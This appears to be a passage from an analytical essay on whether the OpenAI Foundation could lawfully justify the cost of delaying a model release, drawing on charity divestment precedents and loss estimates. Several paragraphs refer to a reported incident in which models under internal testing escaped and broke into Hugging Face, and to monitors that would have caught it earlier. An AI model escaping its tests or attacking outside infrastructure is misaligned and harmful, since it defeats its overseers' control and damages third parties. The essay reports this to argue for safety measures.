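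### Closeness to the purpose and power over the outcome

A delay would serve the OpenAI Foundation's purpose more directly than any divestment on record has served an investor's. Wellcome's tobacco rule keeps a health charity out of a business that causes disease, but Wellcome does not exist to reform cigarette companies. The Foundation's mission is about how AGI turns out, and the company it controls is trying to build AGI. The directors would not need to stretch their purpose, as a university must when it argues that oil shares damage education. Nor would they have to justify the decision for 14,000 separate funds, as Harvard would, because the whole stake serves one mission.

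A director could also oppose a delay for the sake of the mission rather than profit, because benefiting humanity includes giving people useful AI. OpenAI's directors would have to judge whether the danger of releasing a particular model outweighed the good it would do. This is harder than recognising that tobacco conflicts with a cancer charity's purpose, because cigarettes do not also help to fight cancer.

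The main difference between a delay and a divestment is that a delay changes what the company does, which strengthens the case for accepting a loss. When a university sells oil shares, someone else buys them and the company drills as before, whereas the Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Thomas Schelling's objection to costly symbolic gestures therefore has much less force against a delay.

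That advantage depends on the directors' willingness to use their power. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote with two colleagues in a paper on OpenAI that protecting the charitable interest would probably be a "heroic task" against the profit incentives. Since then, the OpenAI Foundation has acquired a fortune that rises and falls with the company's value. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other charities worry about the Foundation's independence. A director who sincerely believes in the Foundation's grants has a respectable reason to avoid slowing the company, and that may influence the board more than greed would.

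### The size of the loss and who shares it

The possible loss is large compared with most losses from divestment, which weakens the case. CalPERS lost just under 1 percent of its fund over nearly twenty years by excluding tobacco. The basic delay would cost the Foundation 4.65 percent of its stake at once. As a share of annual spending, that is slightly more than the 4 percent that the Rockefeller Brothers Fund risked by divesting from fossil fuels. If rivals also took a tenth of the company's value, the loss would be about a seventh of annual spending, the low end of the losses that Swarthmore forecast and refused to accept.

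The Foundation could reduce this risk in advance. Because its control comes from the Class N shares, it could sell half its ordinary shares, put the money into a diversified portfolio and keep the power to delay a model. The basic delay would then cost it about $2.3 billion instead of $4.65 billion. The public listing planned for 2027 should make such sales easier, though selling while the directors were privately planning a delay would raise serious legal problems. Diversifying would also make sense for a charity that intends to make grants for decades, and the directors might find it easier to act independently if its wealth depended less on the company's growth.

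An endowment that excludes an industry pays the whole cost itself, but when the Foundation slows OpenAI, the other shareholders pay most of it. If the basic delay cost a 26 percent holder $4.65 billion, it would cost all shareholders about $17.9 billion. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reports that Microsoft has a 27 percent stake, so Microsoft would lose about $4.8 billion.

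This makes safety cheaper for the Foundation, because the other shareholders give up nearly three dollars for each dollar it gives up. But those shareholders have good reason to resist, and the company needs them to help fund its data centres. If investors came to expect delays, they would pay less for new shares, a cost not included in the calculation. The Foundation's legal position is stronger. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation normally have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, but OpenAI's undertakings require its directors to leave those interests out of safety decisions. Anyone who has invested since October 2025 could have known this.

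### Rivals and reversibility

Rivals weaken the case for a delay more than anything else does, because they can win customers while OpenAI waits and can release an equally dangerous model themselves. Deutscher reports that Anthropic, a competing AI company, increased its quarterly revenue by 1,127 percent in a year, while OpenAI's annualised revenue grew 77 percent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have similar abilities to the models that broke into Hugging Face. If a rival released a similar model two months into a six-month delay by OpenAI, the delay might prevent only about two months of harm.

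A rival may take the place of an AI company that slows down, just as another investor buys divested shares, but the two cases differ in three ways. Buyers replace a seller at once, whereas a rival may need months to catch up with the leading model. A delay can also address dangers that rivals do not affect. The July break-in came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, and no competitor could have prevented it by being more careful. Finally, the mission does not require OpenAI to win. The company's Charter, which it promised to keep publishing, commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first.

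A delay at an AI company is harder to undo than a sale of shares. CalPERS could have reversed its tobacco exclusion easily, paying at most $15 million in trading expenses to buy back the shares. OpenAI could end a delay at any time, but it could not recover the lost months, and customers who had moved their work to a rival's system might not return.

Releasing a dangerous model may be even harder to undo. If the model helped someone carry out an attack, withdrawing it would not repair the damage, and if the model's weights (the numbers that define it) leaked, OpenAI could not withdraw it at all. The directors can also limit their commitment by approving a delay one month at a time and requiring new evidence before each renewal, which gives them five chances to stop a six-month delay. A charity that delays a product remains in control and can do it again, so Jeremy Farrar's complaint that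 Wellcome could make the grand gesture of divesting only once does not apply.

### Investment or programme asset

American courts examine a charity's investments, which UPMIFA governs, more strictly than its programme assets. How closely a court would look at a delay could therefore depend on whether the Foundation's shares count as investments or programme assets.

The two kinds of shares probably count as different kinds of asset. The Class N shares exist to control the company and have no obvious value as an investment, so they look like a programme asset. OpenAI has consistently described the ordinary shares as a source of money for grants, so they look like an investment. Taylor's description of the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation supports that view, and critics of a delay could quote it.

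A delay would be an exercise of control, through the Class N shares or the Safety and Security Committee. A court would probably treat it as a decision about the charity's own work, even though it lowered the value of the charity's investments. Similarly, a university that closes a profitable executive course because the teaching is bad has made an academic decision, even though its budget shrinks. Treating the delay this way would make the loss easier to justify. No court has decided the point for a charity like the Foundation, however, so the directors would be wise to keep a record that could satisfy the stricter standard. If a court did apply UPMIFA, the directors could still rely on its clause about an asset's special value to the charity's purposes.

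### What safety gain would justify the cost

The Foundation would easily pass the American expenditure test. Making AI safer is one of the two aims of its $25 billion commitment, so it could lawfully spend $4.65 billion, a little under a fifth of the total, on reducing the dangers of OpenAI's models.

The directors must still decide whether the delay is a reasonable use of $4.65 billion. They can roughly estimate how much the delay would have to lower the probability of harm by dividing its cost by the harm they fear. If a model could cause $1 trillion of damage, the required reduction is about half a percentage point. For damage of $100 billion, it is 4.65 points. If rivals took a tenth of the company's value, the required reductions would rise to about 1.4 and 14 points.

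Supporters of the forgone-grants argument could object that this method values a dollar of grants at only a dollar, when good health grants may produce much more. If each dollar granted did ten dollars' worth of good, the delay would have to lower the probability of a trillion-dollar disaster by about 4.65 percentage points, which is much harder to show. If there were also an even chance that a competitor's model would cause the same disaster anyway, the delay would have to reduce the risk from OpenAI's own model by twice as much. But some of what the Foundation lost to rivals would not be lost to the world, because customers would still have the products.

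Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, so the directors would do better to ask what the company would do with the time. OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in provides an example. The company had not run its monitors on the tests in which the models escaped, and it found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. In a later test, the setup it uses for ordinary customers cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A delay to install safeguards like these would reduce risk by a large and identifiable amount, and it might take weeks rather than six months. A delay for general caution, with no plan for the time, would cost the same per month and be much harder to defend.

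The directors should also ask whether spending $4.65 billion another way would do more for safety. The Foundation could fund outside research, testing or better defences against cyberattack and let the company release the model. That may be the better choice for many risks, particularly if rivals are close behind. But grants cannot make the company wait or remove a flaw from a model already in use. When the danger lies in one model and the company knows how to reduce it, a delay gives the company time to do so before release.

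Another way to examine the decision is Green's balancing test in Butler-Sloss, which weighs the conflict with a charity's purposes against the financial loss, though English law does not bind a Delaware charity. Suppose the committee has test results showing that a model can break into outside systems, and engineers expect to fix the problem within six months. The conflict is well documented and very serious. The loss is also almost certain, but at 4.65 percent it leaves the Foundation able to do most of what it planned. An English court would be unlikely to call a delay unreasonable, especially if the directors had recorded the estimate that the Sainsbury trustees never obtained.

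The result would be less certain if the directors had only a general worry about powerful AI and the likely loss were 14 percent because competitors already had similar models. A court might still accept the decision, but the directors would have to explain why a small reduction in a vague risk was worth losing a seventh of their future grants.

English trustees may also consider the financial harm that a bad investment could do to their charity. If a disaster would destroy 30 percent of a $100 billion stake, the directors would expect no overall loss from a delay that lowered the disaster's probability by 15.5 points.

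OpenAI's directors could not properly rely on that argument when deciding about safety, because the undertakings exclude shareholders' financial interests whether they favour a delay or oppose it. The committee also could not carry out all of Green's balancing exercise, which requires trustees to weigh the financial loss. On this point the undertakings are closer to Christopher McCall's advice that charities must leave conflicting investments whatever the financial loss, though Green rejected that advice for English charities. University boards were on safer legal ground when they called a sale financially prudent, but the safest ground for OpenAI's directors is a written finding that the mission required the delay.
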